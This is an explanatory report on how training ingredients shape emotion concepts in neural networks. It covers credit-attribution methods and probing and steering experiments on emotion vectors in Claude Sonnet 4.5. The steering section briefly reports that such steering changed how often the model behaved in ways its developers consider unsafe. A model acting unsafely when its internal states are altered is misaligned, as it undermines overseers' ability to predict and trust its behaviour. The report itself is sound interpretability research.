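# How training data, training objectives and learning algorithms shape learned concepts such as human emotion

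## Affect, learned concepts and the three ingredients of training

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a person. Many networks are trained only to predict how a text continues, but such a network can still learn to distinguish happy passages from sad ones. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the text of product reviews, without labels marking them as positive or negative.

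Something in the training must account for that. One candidate is the data, since the reviews are full of praise and complaint. Another is the objective, because an angry review continues differently from a contented one, and a network that distinguishes the two will predict better. The third is the algorithm, which here includes how the program arranges its computations, how large it is, and the rule by which it changes its weights. Weighing these explanations against each other requires some care about what affect is and what it would mean to have learned it.

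### Valence, arousal and named emotions

Affect is the general word for feelings, moods and emotions. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, use it for plain pleasure and displeasure, for moods such as cheerfulness and irritability, and for emotions such as joy, anger and embarrassment. These states differ largely in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. The two vary separately, even in the associations of ordinary words. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, gave raters these examples: *flower* is pleasant and calm, *party* pleasant and active, *murderer* unpleasant and active, and *negligent* unpleasant and inactive.

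Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed that emotions lie in a circle on these two axes. Valence runs from left to right, arousal runs from bottom to top, and angles are measured from the pleasant end. Pleasure is at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. Similar feelings are close together, and opposite feelings are 180° apart. An emotion word at angle θ on the circle has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ. Russell placed *excited* at 48.6°, which gives a valence of 0.66 and an arousal of 0.75, and *sad* at 207.5°, which gives −0.89 and −0.46. Milder feelings are closer to the center.

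He got the angles by having people sort words. Thirty-six students put 28 emotion words into the eight categories just listed and then arranged the categories around a circle. Ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the most common answer matched it at every position. Another 34 students were not asked to make a circle and only grouped the same 28 words by similarity. A statistical method that places similar items close together produced almost the same arrangement from their groupings.

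Arranging emotions in a circle fixes their positions relative to one another, but not which axes to draw through the circle. LaRowe and colleagues discuss a well-known version with the axes turned by 45°, so that one runs from excited to sluggish and the other from distressed to relaxed. Psychologists who use that version call its axes "positive affect" and "negative affect", and in their terms happiness is not an example of positive affect. A claim that a network represents positive affect is therefore ambiguous unless its author specifies the axis.

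Another limitation of the circle is that *afraid* and *angry* lie close together on Russell's plots, since both are unpleasant and highly activated. A network that had learned only valence and arousal could tell happy passages from sad ones but would still confuse a frightened writer with a furious one. Mohammad's lexicon has a third axis, dominance, for how much control someone has over a situation, which may help distinguish fear from anger. Russell thought such extra axes describe the causes and consequences of an emotion more than the emotion itself.

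The other common scheme sorts emotions into named kinds. The review *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation* describes two such lists: Paul Ekman's, which has happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and Robert Plutchik's, which has roughly the same six plus trust and anticipation. Pride is on neither list. Psychologists who study it tend to group it with shame, guilt and embarrassment as a self-conscious emotion, as *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* does. Whether any of these names picks out a natural category is disputed. For the study of networks, the practical difference is that named kinds are more detailed. A system that can identify fear also has information about valence and arousal, which are not enough on their own to identify fear.

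### Four things a network might learn about an emotion

A network that "recognizes emotion" could have learned about what an emotion word means, what emotion a person shows, what emotion an observer attributes to them, or what they feel. These differ when people are polite, ironic or discreet. Suppose a guest has been rude all evening and the waiter, smiling broadly, tells him it was a pleasure. The word *pleasure* has its usual meaning, and the waiter shows cheerfulness. The guest thinks the waiter is cheerful, while a colleague at the bar thinks he is furious. The waiter may be the only one who can report what he feels.

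The meaning of emotion words is the easiest to determine. Mohammad's lexicon gives valence, arousal and dominance scores for about 55,000 English words and phrases. For the new entries, an average of about eight people rated each term from −3 to 3, and Mohammad averaged their ratings and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. Valence scores from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.99. He instructed raters to give the answer most English speakers would agree with, so the scores describe a shared convention rather than any individual's mood.

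People show emotion through face, voice, gesture and wording. Emotional expression in language can be subtle, ambiguous or deceptive, and the writer may not be conscious of it, as Mohammad (2026) points out in a talk on emotion lexicons. Observers attribute an emotion to the person by judging this evidence. An annotator who marks a stranger's message "angry" is recording such an attribution, which could be wrong about the stranger even if most readers would give the same answer.

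Researchers mostly rely on self-report to study what people feel. Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. The ratings produced the same circle, with small shifts that moved *sad*, *gloomy* and *depressed* closer to pure displeasure. The two strongest dimensions accounted for 45.8% of the variation in ratings of the 28 words he analyzed.

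This agreement supports the circle but makes it harder to interpret what a network has learned. If knowledge of words and reports of feeling both produce a ring with valence and arousal as its axes, finding such a ring inside a network would not show which of the two the network has learned. Russell's own view adds to the problem, because he held that people use one mental map of emotion both to interpret others and to describe themselves. If he is right, self-reports are partly evidence about that map.

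A network that learns from text alone has access to how people use emotion words, what emotions they show in writing, and what they say about each other's emotions. It has access to their feelings only as far as writers disclose them. None of this concerns what the network itself might feel. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studies a model's representations of emotion concepts and states that they do not imply any subjective experience.

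### One step of training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the line *So long and thanks for*. The program first cuts the line into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one to use as input.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small units that multiply the incoming numbers by weights and combine the results to produce new lists. The pattern of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. If the network encodes that a passage is sad, it must do so somewhere in these numbers.

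The last layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook gives an example with a vocabulary of four words and these scores: *all* 1.2, *the* 0.9, *your* 0.1, *that* −0.5. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. The prediction is the resulting set of probabilities, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

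Now the program compares the prediction with the text, where the next word is *all*. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word:

loss = −ln p(correct word) = −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82

If the text had continued with *that*, the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The loss is near zero when the model gives the actual next word a probability close to 1, and it grows large as that probability approaches 0.

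The weight update comes last. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimizer, usually some form of gradient descent, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The slope of the loss with respect to the correct word's score is that word's probability minus one, here −0.56. For every other word, the slope is that word's probability. The step therefore raises the score of *all* and lowers the other scores, with the largest drop for *the*, the most probable wrong word. The program then moves forward one word and repeats the process, keeping the true word in the text regardless of what it predicted. In practice, it averages the loss over many positions before each update, and large models train on trillions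 of tokens.

This procedure doesn't explicitly involve emotion, but we can expect emotion to matter because it affects what people write. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the example that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. If a pattern in the network's representations varies with the writer's anger, it will improve the predictions, and the updates will tend to strengthen it. This is a reason to think such a pattern would be useful, but training may not always produce one, because other patterns might lower the loss just as well.

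### Where data, objective and algorithm enter

The PyImageSearch tutorial *the four key ingredients when training any neural network* (2021) lists a dataset, an architecture, a loss function and an optimization method. Combining the architecture and the optimization method reduces these to three.

- **Training data** are the examples, with any labels attached to them. In the step above they supplied both the line and the word that followed it.
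- The **training objective** is the quantity that training raises or lowers, here the loss on the next word.
- The **learning algorithm** is what pursues that objective on those data: the architecture (how the units connect), the optimizer, the starting weights and the scale.

Training the same network on tide tables instead of reviews changes the data. Hiding a word in the middle of a sentence and predicting it from the words on both sides changes the objective but not the text. Replacing the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with an older recurrent design changes the algorithm.

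The three ingredients overlap a little. A network that predicts hidden words has to use the text after the gap, so its architecture usually changes along with its objective. The overlap is greater for scale. Jurafsky and Martin name three main determinants of a model's performance: the number of its weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation. The amount of text is part of the data, and the other two are part of the algorithm. But they also report a rule of thumb that a developer with four times as much computation available should roughly double both the size of the model and the amount of text. Where developers follow it, the larger of two models has usually trained on more text as well.

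### Labels and stages

Supervised training uses inputs paired with correct answers; *Large Language Models*, a university lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026), describes it as training directly on labeled data. For emotion, the pair might be a message and the label "fear", usually assigned by a human annotator. Unsupervised training uses no labels for the concept under study. Next-word prediction is a self-supervised form of this, because the text supplies the correct answers. The term "unsupervised" can mislead, because a network trained without emotion labels still meets emotion words constantly, in ordinary sentences like *I was terrified*. It lacks only an annotator's label for a whole passage as the answer to learn.

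In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three parts of post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to produce the chosen one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check.

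In post-training, instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss and mostly changes the data, while preference alignment changes both the data and the objective. Knowing that post-training altered how a model represents emotion is therefore not enough to tell which ingredient of training caused the change.

### What counts as having learned a concept

Here, an emotion concept is whatever lets a system sort, predict or produce cases of an emotion across varied situations. Low prediction error is not enough to show that a network has one, because the network may have memorized its training text. For example, a network trained often enough on a famous funeral speech may continue it word for word without having learned anything that would help it continue a different one.

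Reliance on a surface cue is hard to rule out because the cue works most of the time. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) asks whether the emotion circuits reported in language models detect emotional meaning or only emotion words such as "devastated". The sentence *A year later his cup was still by the sink, and she washed around it* conveys grief without any emotion word, while *We are devastated to announce that we have run out of cinnamon buns* contains one but conveys very little grief. A system that relies on emotion words would misread both. Sofroniew and colleagues describe emotion representations that respond to open expressions of an emotion, to mentions of someone known to be feeling it, and to situations likely to provoke it.

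Even people do not separate emotion categories sharply. When Russell's students sorted *afraid*, 22 of the 36 put it under distress and 11 under arousal, and he concluded that emotion words name fuzzy sets, in which membership decreases gradually. A network whose output is uncertain for cases people disagree about may therefore have learned the concept quite well.

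## What it means for one ingredient to contribute more than another

Suppose a network has learned to recognize fear in varied passages, and a researcher credits this more to its training data than to its learning algorithm. It isn't clear what this means, because every weight results from the algorithm working on the data. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974, reprinted 2006) describes the same difficulty for genes and environments. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man lays the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, it makes no sense to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar.

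We can still compare what happens when an ingredient changes. There are at least four ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same network.

### Four readings of "contributes more"

An ingredient is *necessary* if the network doesn't learn the concept without it. Every network needs some data, some objective and some algorithm, so asking whether an ingredient is necessary is only informative for a particular version of it, such as text that mentions fear or the transformer architecture. Researchers test whether that version is necessary by training again without it.

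An ingredient is *sufficient* if the network learns the concept whenever that ingredient is present and the other ingredients are ordinary choices. This depends heavily on which choices count as ordinary. For example, a transformer is an ordinary choice today, but transformers did not exist in 2012.

*Variance explained* is a property of a collection of networks. Researchers gather networks that differ in several ingredients, score each network on the concept, and calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with each ingredient.

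The *Shapley value* is a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. To apply it to training, we add the improved ingredients one at a time, in every possible order, and average each ingredient's gain across those orders.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher trains four networks and tests each with a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read from a network's representations whether a passage expresses fear. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe's accuracy, in percent, is:

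| | Weak algorithm | Strong algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | 55 | 60 |
| Rich data | 62 | 90 |

Better data adds 7 points with the weak algorithm and 30 with the strong one. A better algorithm adds 5 points on poor data and 28 on rich data. The effect of each ingredient depends on the other, so neither has a single correct effect size.

If we require 80% accuracy before we say a network has learned the concept, rich data and the strong algorithm are both necessary. Rich data is also sufficient if the strong algorithm counts as an ordinary choice, but not otherwise. If we require only 58%, either improvement is sufficient on its own and neither is necessary.

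For two ingredients, there are only two orders in which to add them, so the Shapley value is the average of two gains:

data = ½ × (62 − 55) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 18.5

algorithm = ½ × (60 − 55) + ½ × (90 − 62) = 16.5

The two values add up to 35, which is the whole improvement from 55 to 90. With three ingredients there are six orders, and the researcher has to train eight networks instead of four.

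One principled argument for dividing the gain this way is that only the Shapley value meets four conditions, listed in *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019). The shares must add up to the total. An ingredient that never changes the score must get nothing. Two ingredients with identical effects must get equal shares. If we add two scores together, each ingredient's share of the combined score must be the sum of its shares of the two.

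The data's 53% share depends on how we choose to divide the gain, so it doesn't show that the data is responsible for 53% of what the network learned. Of the 35 points, 7 come from improving the data alone and 5 from improving the algorithm alone. The other 23 appear only when both improve, and the Shapley value splits them equally. That is a reasonable convention, but as with Lewontin's wall, nothing in the networks makes half of those points belong to the data. The data's share of the total gain is 20% if we improve the data first and 86% if we improve it last.

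The shares also depend on what we compare against. Suppose we replace the weak algorithm with a program that always gives the same answer, which scores 50 on either dataset. The data's Shapley value is now 15 and the algorithm's is 25, so the ranking has reversed, even though the strong algorithm and both datasets are the same.

Yona and colleagues used a baseline much like this in a real experiment. They trained a classifier to recognize gender from 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. It was 22.9 percentage points more accurate on white men than on Black women. Their baseline was a perfectly fair classifier, such as one that gives everyone the same answer. Compared with that baseline, the algorithm was responsible for 22.1 of the 22.9 points. But the baseline is equally fair whatever data it is trained on, so the data could only make a difference in combination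 with the actual learning algorithm. The algorithm's large share therefore doesn't show that unbalanced data hardly matters.

Their method also treats each training example as a separate player, so it averages an algorithm's advantage over training sets of every size. In predicting ovarian cancer from health records, logistic regression was 71.9% accurate when trained on the full training set, compared with 69.0% for a random forest. Because the random forest did better on smaller samples, it still received a positive value relative to logistic regression, which would seem odd to someone who only cares about the finished system.

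### Why the answer depends on which networks are compared

Another problem with variance explained is that it depends on how many networks of each kind the researcher collects. With one network in each cell of the table, the data explains 46% of the variance in accuracy, the algorithm explains 36%, and their interaction explains 18%. Suppose the researcher instead collects 200 networks, of which 190 use the strong algorithm and 10 the weak one, with half of each group trained on rich data. The data then explains about 92% of the variance and the algorithm about 6%, even though the four accuracies in the table haven't changed. If 190 of the 200 networks had rich data instead, and the algorithms were evenly split, the algorithm would explain 89% and the data 8%.

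If every model in a study is a transformer trained by gradient descent, the algorithm will look unimportant, but the study provides no evidence about what a different algorithm would have done.

This was Lewontin's main point about heritability, the share of variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. Genes may explain little of the variation because the trait hardly depends on them, or because everyone in the population has the same versions of the genes that matter. The analysis can't distinguish these cases. A high share also doesn't mean that the environment has no effect, since even a trait with a heritability of 1.0 could change completely in a new environment.

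He also warned against assuming that holding one cause fixed will reduce the total variation. In our example, the variance of the four scores is 187. If we keep only the two networks with the strong algorithm, the variance rises to 225.

Lewontin thought researchers should study what biologists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. In his example, fruit fly larvae were raised at three temperatures. Many of the genotypes changed rank as the temperature changed, so which one was better depended on the temperature. The exception is when effects are additive. If better data added the same number of points under every algorithm, we could state its effect without mentioning the algorithm.

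Lewontin considered such tables impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Researchers can train the same architecture on many datasets, so the obstacle for networks is mostly cost. But even a complete table would leave some causes unidentified. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between effects and the measurable factors behind them. In our example, we could know that rich data adds 30 points without knowing whether its vocabulary, topics or quantity made the difference.

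Published estimates for language models vary in this way. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used Shapley values to divide credit for the improvement in next-word prediction between pairs of models. Better algorithms received about 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only about 5% for the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, another transformer, in 2019. In image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gave algorithms 64.9% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and computing power 35.1%. Data received none because both networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs.

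These shares also depend on how researchers define the ingredients. Ho and colleagues count a model's size separately from its algorithm, whereas size is part of the algorithm as defined here. Including size raises the algorithm's share in the GPT-2 comparison from about 5% to between 49% and 54%. The result is a range because their method can't separate the effects of better data from those of better use of the same data.

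An algorithm's advantage can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much computation it took to train small transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, to the same prediction error. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers at one error level and 29 times as much at a lower one.

They also found an interaction in the opposite direction from our example. When they tested a set of algorithmic improvements one by one and multiplied the gains, the product was 21.7, but a network with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. In a case like this, testing each change separately overstates how much the changes contribute.

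Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data. They point out that prediction error depends on the text being predicted, which makes datasets hard to compare. This problem is easier to avoid when studying emotion concepts, because researchers can test every network on the same passages, whatever it was trained on.

### Cases where the ingredients overlap

All of this assumes we can tell which ingredient has changed. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) sorted 82 image models by how their training differed from that of a typical model. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap, since a new architecture may need new settings to train well. Of the 82 models, 51 differ only in settings such as the learning rate, and just two differ mainly in their objective. Some kinds of training are even harder to classify, so we need a convention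 for them.

An annotator's label that a message is angry affects the network only if the objective uses it. In this report, labels count as data, and the requirement to predict them counts as part of the objective. Correcting wrong labels therefore changes only the data, while switching from predicting words to predicting emotion labels changes both the data and the objective.

Labels count as data, but when they are wrong, the learning algorithm can also contribute to the resulting errors. Yona and colleagues describe a case where one group of training examples had the wrong labels. A simple classifier couldn't fit the wrong labels and scored 100% on a correctly labeled test, while a more flexible one learned them and scored 80%. The drop in score required both the wrong labels and the flexible algorithm, and the Shapley calculation divided it between them.

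Image augmentation means altering training pictures, for instance by cropping or recoloring them. In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar representations, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. The alterations determine what the network should ignore. If they change the colors, for example, training discourages the network from using a flushed face as a sign of anger. Augmentation therefore counts as part of the objective in contrastive learning, but as data when it only adds labeled examples to supervised training.

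In distillation, a smaller network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, called the teacher. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues class distillation as a difference in objective. But the teacher's probabilities serve the same purpose as an annotator's labels, so for consistency they count as data here, and the requirement to match them counts as part of the objective. Switching from ordinary training to distillation therefore changes both the data and the objective, while switching teachers changes only the data.

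Text written by another model is simpler to classify. It counts as data, because a network can learn from it by ordinary next-word prediction. With both model-written text and distillation, though, crediting the data gives only part of the explanation, because another model's training helped to produce that data. If a small network learns about embarrassment from stories that a larger model wrote, the larger model's own data, objective and algorithm all helped to shape those stories.

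Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because the network produces much of what it learns from. It writes a reply, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompts and any human ratings used to build the scoring program count as data, and the score is the objective. The replies don't count as a separate ingredient. If two networks of different sizes start with the same prompts and scoring program, they may write different replies and learn different things from them. That difference counts as an effect of the algorithm, even though the networks learned from different text.

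Lewontin noticed something similar in animals. Those with a heat-sensitive genotype may seek out cooler habitats, so their genes cause part of the difference between environments. With networks, researchers can at least separate the two afterwards by saving the replies and using them as data to train a second network.

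## How researchers test whether a network has an emotion concept

To compare networks, researchers need a way to score each one on a concept. One way is to ask the network what emotion a passage expresses, but its answers depend partly on how the question is worded. When Khan, Ather and colleagues asked a small language model whether sentences from movie reviews were positive or negative, its accuracy ranged from 79% to 88% across four wordings of the question (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026). A network that wasn't trained to follow instructions may not give a usable answer.

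Researchers also study the network's representations directly. In probing, they try to predict an emotion from the representations. They can also add to the representations (steering) or remove part of them (activation ablation) and see whether the network's output changes.

### Probing, with an example in two dimensions

To build a probe, researchers collect passages labeled with an emotion and run them through the trained network without changing its weights. They record each passage's representation at one layer, usually averaged over the passage's tokens, and look for a direction that separates the emotions. They then test that direction on passages about new topics.

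Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose a network gives these representations to four passages:

| Topic | Frightened writer | Calm writer |
|---|---|---|
| Camping trip | (3, 3) | (0, −1) |
| Dentist | (5, 1) | (2, −3) |

The simplest method is to take a difference of means. The average for the frightened writers is (4, 2), and the average for the calm ones is (1, −2), so the difference is:

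(4, 2) − (1, −2) = (3, 4)

This vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a fear direction of (0.6, 0.8). A passage's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The frightened passages score 4.2 and 3.8, and the calm ones score −0.8 and −1.2. If we put the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 1.5, the probe classifies all four correctly.

Each topic appears once with each emotion, so the topics cancel out when we subtract. If we had used only the frightened camper and the calm dental patient, the difference would have been (1, 6), which mixes fear with camping.

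Now we test the probe on two new topics. On a ferry crossing, the frightened passage is (4, 0) and scores 2.4, while the calm one is (2, 0.5) and scores 1.6. Before a job interview, the frightened passage is (1, 1) and scores 1.4, while the calm one is (−1, 0) and scores −0.6. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe labels both ferry passages frightened and both interview passages calm, so its accuracy is 50%. But the frightened passage scores higher than the calm one on both topics, so the direction carries some information about fear.

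The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen frightened passage scores higher than a randomly chosen calm one. Here there are four pairs of one frightened and one calm passage. The frightened passage with a score of 2.4 scores higher than both calm passages, and the one with 1.4 scores higher than only one of them, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

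Many researchers use logistic regression instead of a difference of means. It adjusts a weight for each number in the representation until the predicted labels match the given ones as closely as possible. This is often more accurate, but the probe can more easily pick up on accidental features of the training passages.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied the difference-of-means method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model, in April 2026. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in total. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through things like actions, dialogue and thoughts.

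The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its representations, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way into the network. They averaged these representations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions.

These vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions in which the model's representations of them varied most. They took the top directions that together accounted for half of the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. Their main findings held without this step, but in the smaller of the two models that Khan and colleagues studied, a similar step raised the average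 AUC for recognizing emotions from 0.62 to 0.88.

Next, Anthropic examined how the 171 vectors were arranged. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they spread out most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among the vectors and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at r = 0.81 and the second with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

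This roughly reproduces Russell's circle. The other 59% of the variation lies outside these two components and may include differences that valence and arousal don't capture, such as the one between fear and anger. The researchers weren't surprised by the layout and treated it as a sanity check, because they expected that a much simpler model of word meanings might produce something similar.

A similar layout appears in other models. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a separate logistic regression probe for each pair of emotions in a set of Reddit comments. They drew a map of the emotions using each probe's accuracy as a distance, since emotions that are easy to tell apart should be far apart. They compared the map with human ratings of valence and arousal, then repeated the comparison with the emotion names shuffled.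 The real names fit significantly better than shuffled ones in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B. However, they built the maps only from comments that the model had already labeled correctly (14% to 21% of them), so the layout might be less clear for harder comments.

To test whether emotion vectors respond to the meaning of a passage or only to its vocabulary, Anthropic wrote messages in which a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the dose. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference. Negation produced a similar pattern. In early layers, the vector for an emotion responded to both "feeling" and "not feeling" that emotion, but by the late layers it responded only when the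 user had the feeling. These results suggest that the model combines words to represent the situation they describe.

### Steering the model's stated preferences

In our example, we can add three units of the fear direction to the representation of the calm camping passage. This steering changes the representation from (0, −1) to (1.8, 1.4) and raises its score from −0.8 to 2.2. The network then continues from the altered representation, and its output should change if later layers use the fear direction.

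Anthropic compared the model's emotion vectors with its preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair of them, and turned the choices into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, for example, while helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities with higher ratings tended to activate the "blissful" vector more (r = 0.71) and the "hostile" vector less (r = −0.74).

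To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers repeated the comparisons while steering the model with an emotion vector as it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated more strongly with the original preferences also changed them more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

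This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices in a specific way. If steering only disrupted the model, we wouldn't expect some vectors to raise the ratings and others to lower them in line with the earlier correlations. But the intervention was large, at half the average size of a representation, so we can't tell from it how much the model's choices depend on these representations in ordinary use. Steering with emotion vectors also affected how often the model behaved in ways its developers consider unsafe.

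### A failed search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. A person who has had bad news, by contrast, usually stays sad while talking about something else.

Anthropic therefore looked for a different direction that would follow one speaker's emotion through a whole conversation. The researchers generated dialogues that began with a description of how a character felt. The character showed the emotion in some dialogues, and in others hid it or discussed an unrelated, neutral topic. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. On dialogues held out from training, the probe was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the topic was neutral.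 Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

These results may not be evidence of a lasting state. When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, and even their scores were very low. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the dialogues they had generated. A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model might retrieve information about a person's emotion from earlier words whenever it is needed.

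The problem didn't show up in the held-out dialogues because they came from the same source as the training dialogues. Testing a probe on new examples is therefore much more convincing when the examples are of a different kind.

### What averaged word vectors can do

Anthropic's researchers prohibited emotion words in their stories so that the vectors would represent emotions rather than the words for them. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested whether this is enough. The study kept the same kind of probe but replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. It represented each story as the average of its words' vectors. This average ignores word order, so "the dog frightened the boy" and "the boy frightened the dog" have the same representation.

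Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used a collection that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The collection covered 12 emotions and 100 topics. Of the 1,300 generated texts, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion despite instructions not to. That left 709 stories and some neutral dialogues. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion from stories about 75 of the topics and tested it on 188 stories about the other 25.

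| Static vectors | AUC, directions from stories | Accuracy, directions from stories | AUC, directions from emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 42% | 0.75 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 |

AUC measures how well the method tells one emotion from the other eleven, averaged over the twelve emotions. Accuracy measures how often it chooses the right emotion out of twelve. Guessing would give 8%, and always choosing the most common emotion would give 11%. The direction in the last column starts from the vector for the emotion word itself, such as *afraid*, and uses no stories, but it still achieves most of the performance of the directions built from stories.

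Prohibiting an emotion word in a story doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. In one of Anthropic's example stories for *desperate*, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is facing arrest. The story never calls him desperate, but many of its words often appear near *desperate* in other texts.

The result also held beyond model-written stories, on Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions, where the static vectors had an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. When Barenholtz removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

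The story experiment is a conceptual replication rather than a direct comparison with Claude. It used stories by a different writer, had one story per emotion and topic instead of 12, and averaged over every word instead of starting at the 50th token. We therefore can't tell how much better Claude would do on the same stories.

Barenholtz tested static vectors on sentences that an earlier study had used to test 25 language models. The static vectors separated painful situations from others with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The static vectors also had trouble telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which the language models could do. So the language models have an advantage, but a probe can succeed quite often using only static vectors.

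The study is a strong objection to treating successful probing as evidence that a model understands emotions in some deeper way, but not to all of Anthropic's evidence. An average of word vectors has no later layers that could act on it, so it can't be compared with the model on steering or changes in behavior. It is also poorly suited to the Tylenol messages, which differ by a single number. Barenholtz accepts both points and says that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from steering, changes in behavior and cases like the Tylenol messages.

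### Random labels and untrained networks

Static vectors provide one baseline for a probe. The probe may also have learned the task itself. A flexible probe with enough examples can memorize which words go with which labels, even if the network has learned nothing about the property.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked on grammar, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build the control task. Researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and use that label wherever the word appears, so *walk* might count as an adjective in every sentence. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels are meaningless, the probe can only succeed by memorizing them. The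 measure of interest is selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 90% on the real task and 85% on random labels, while another scores 86% and 55%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 31 for the second, so the second is better evidence that the network represents the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

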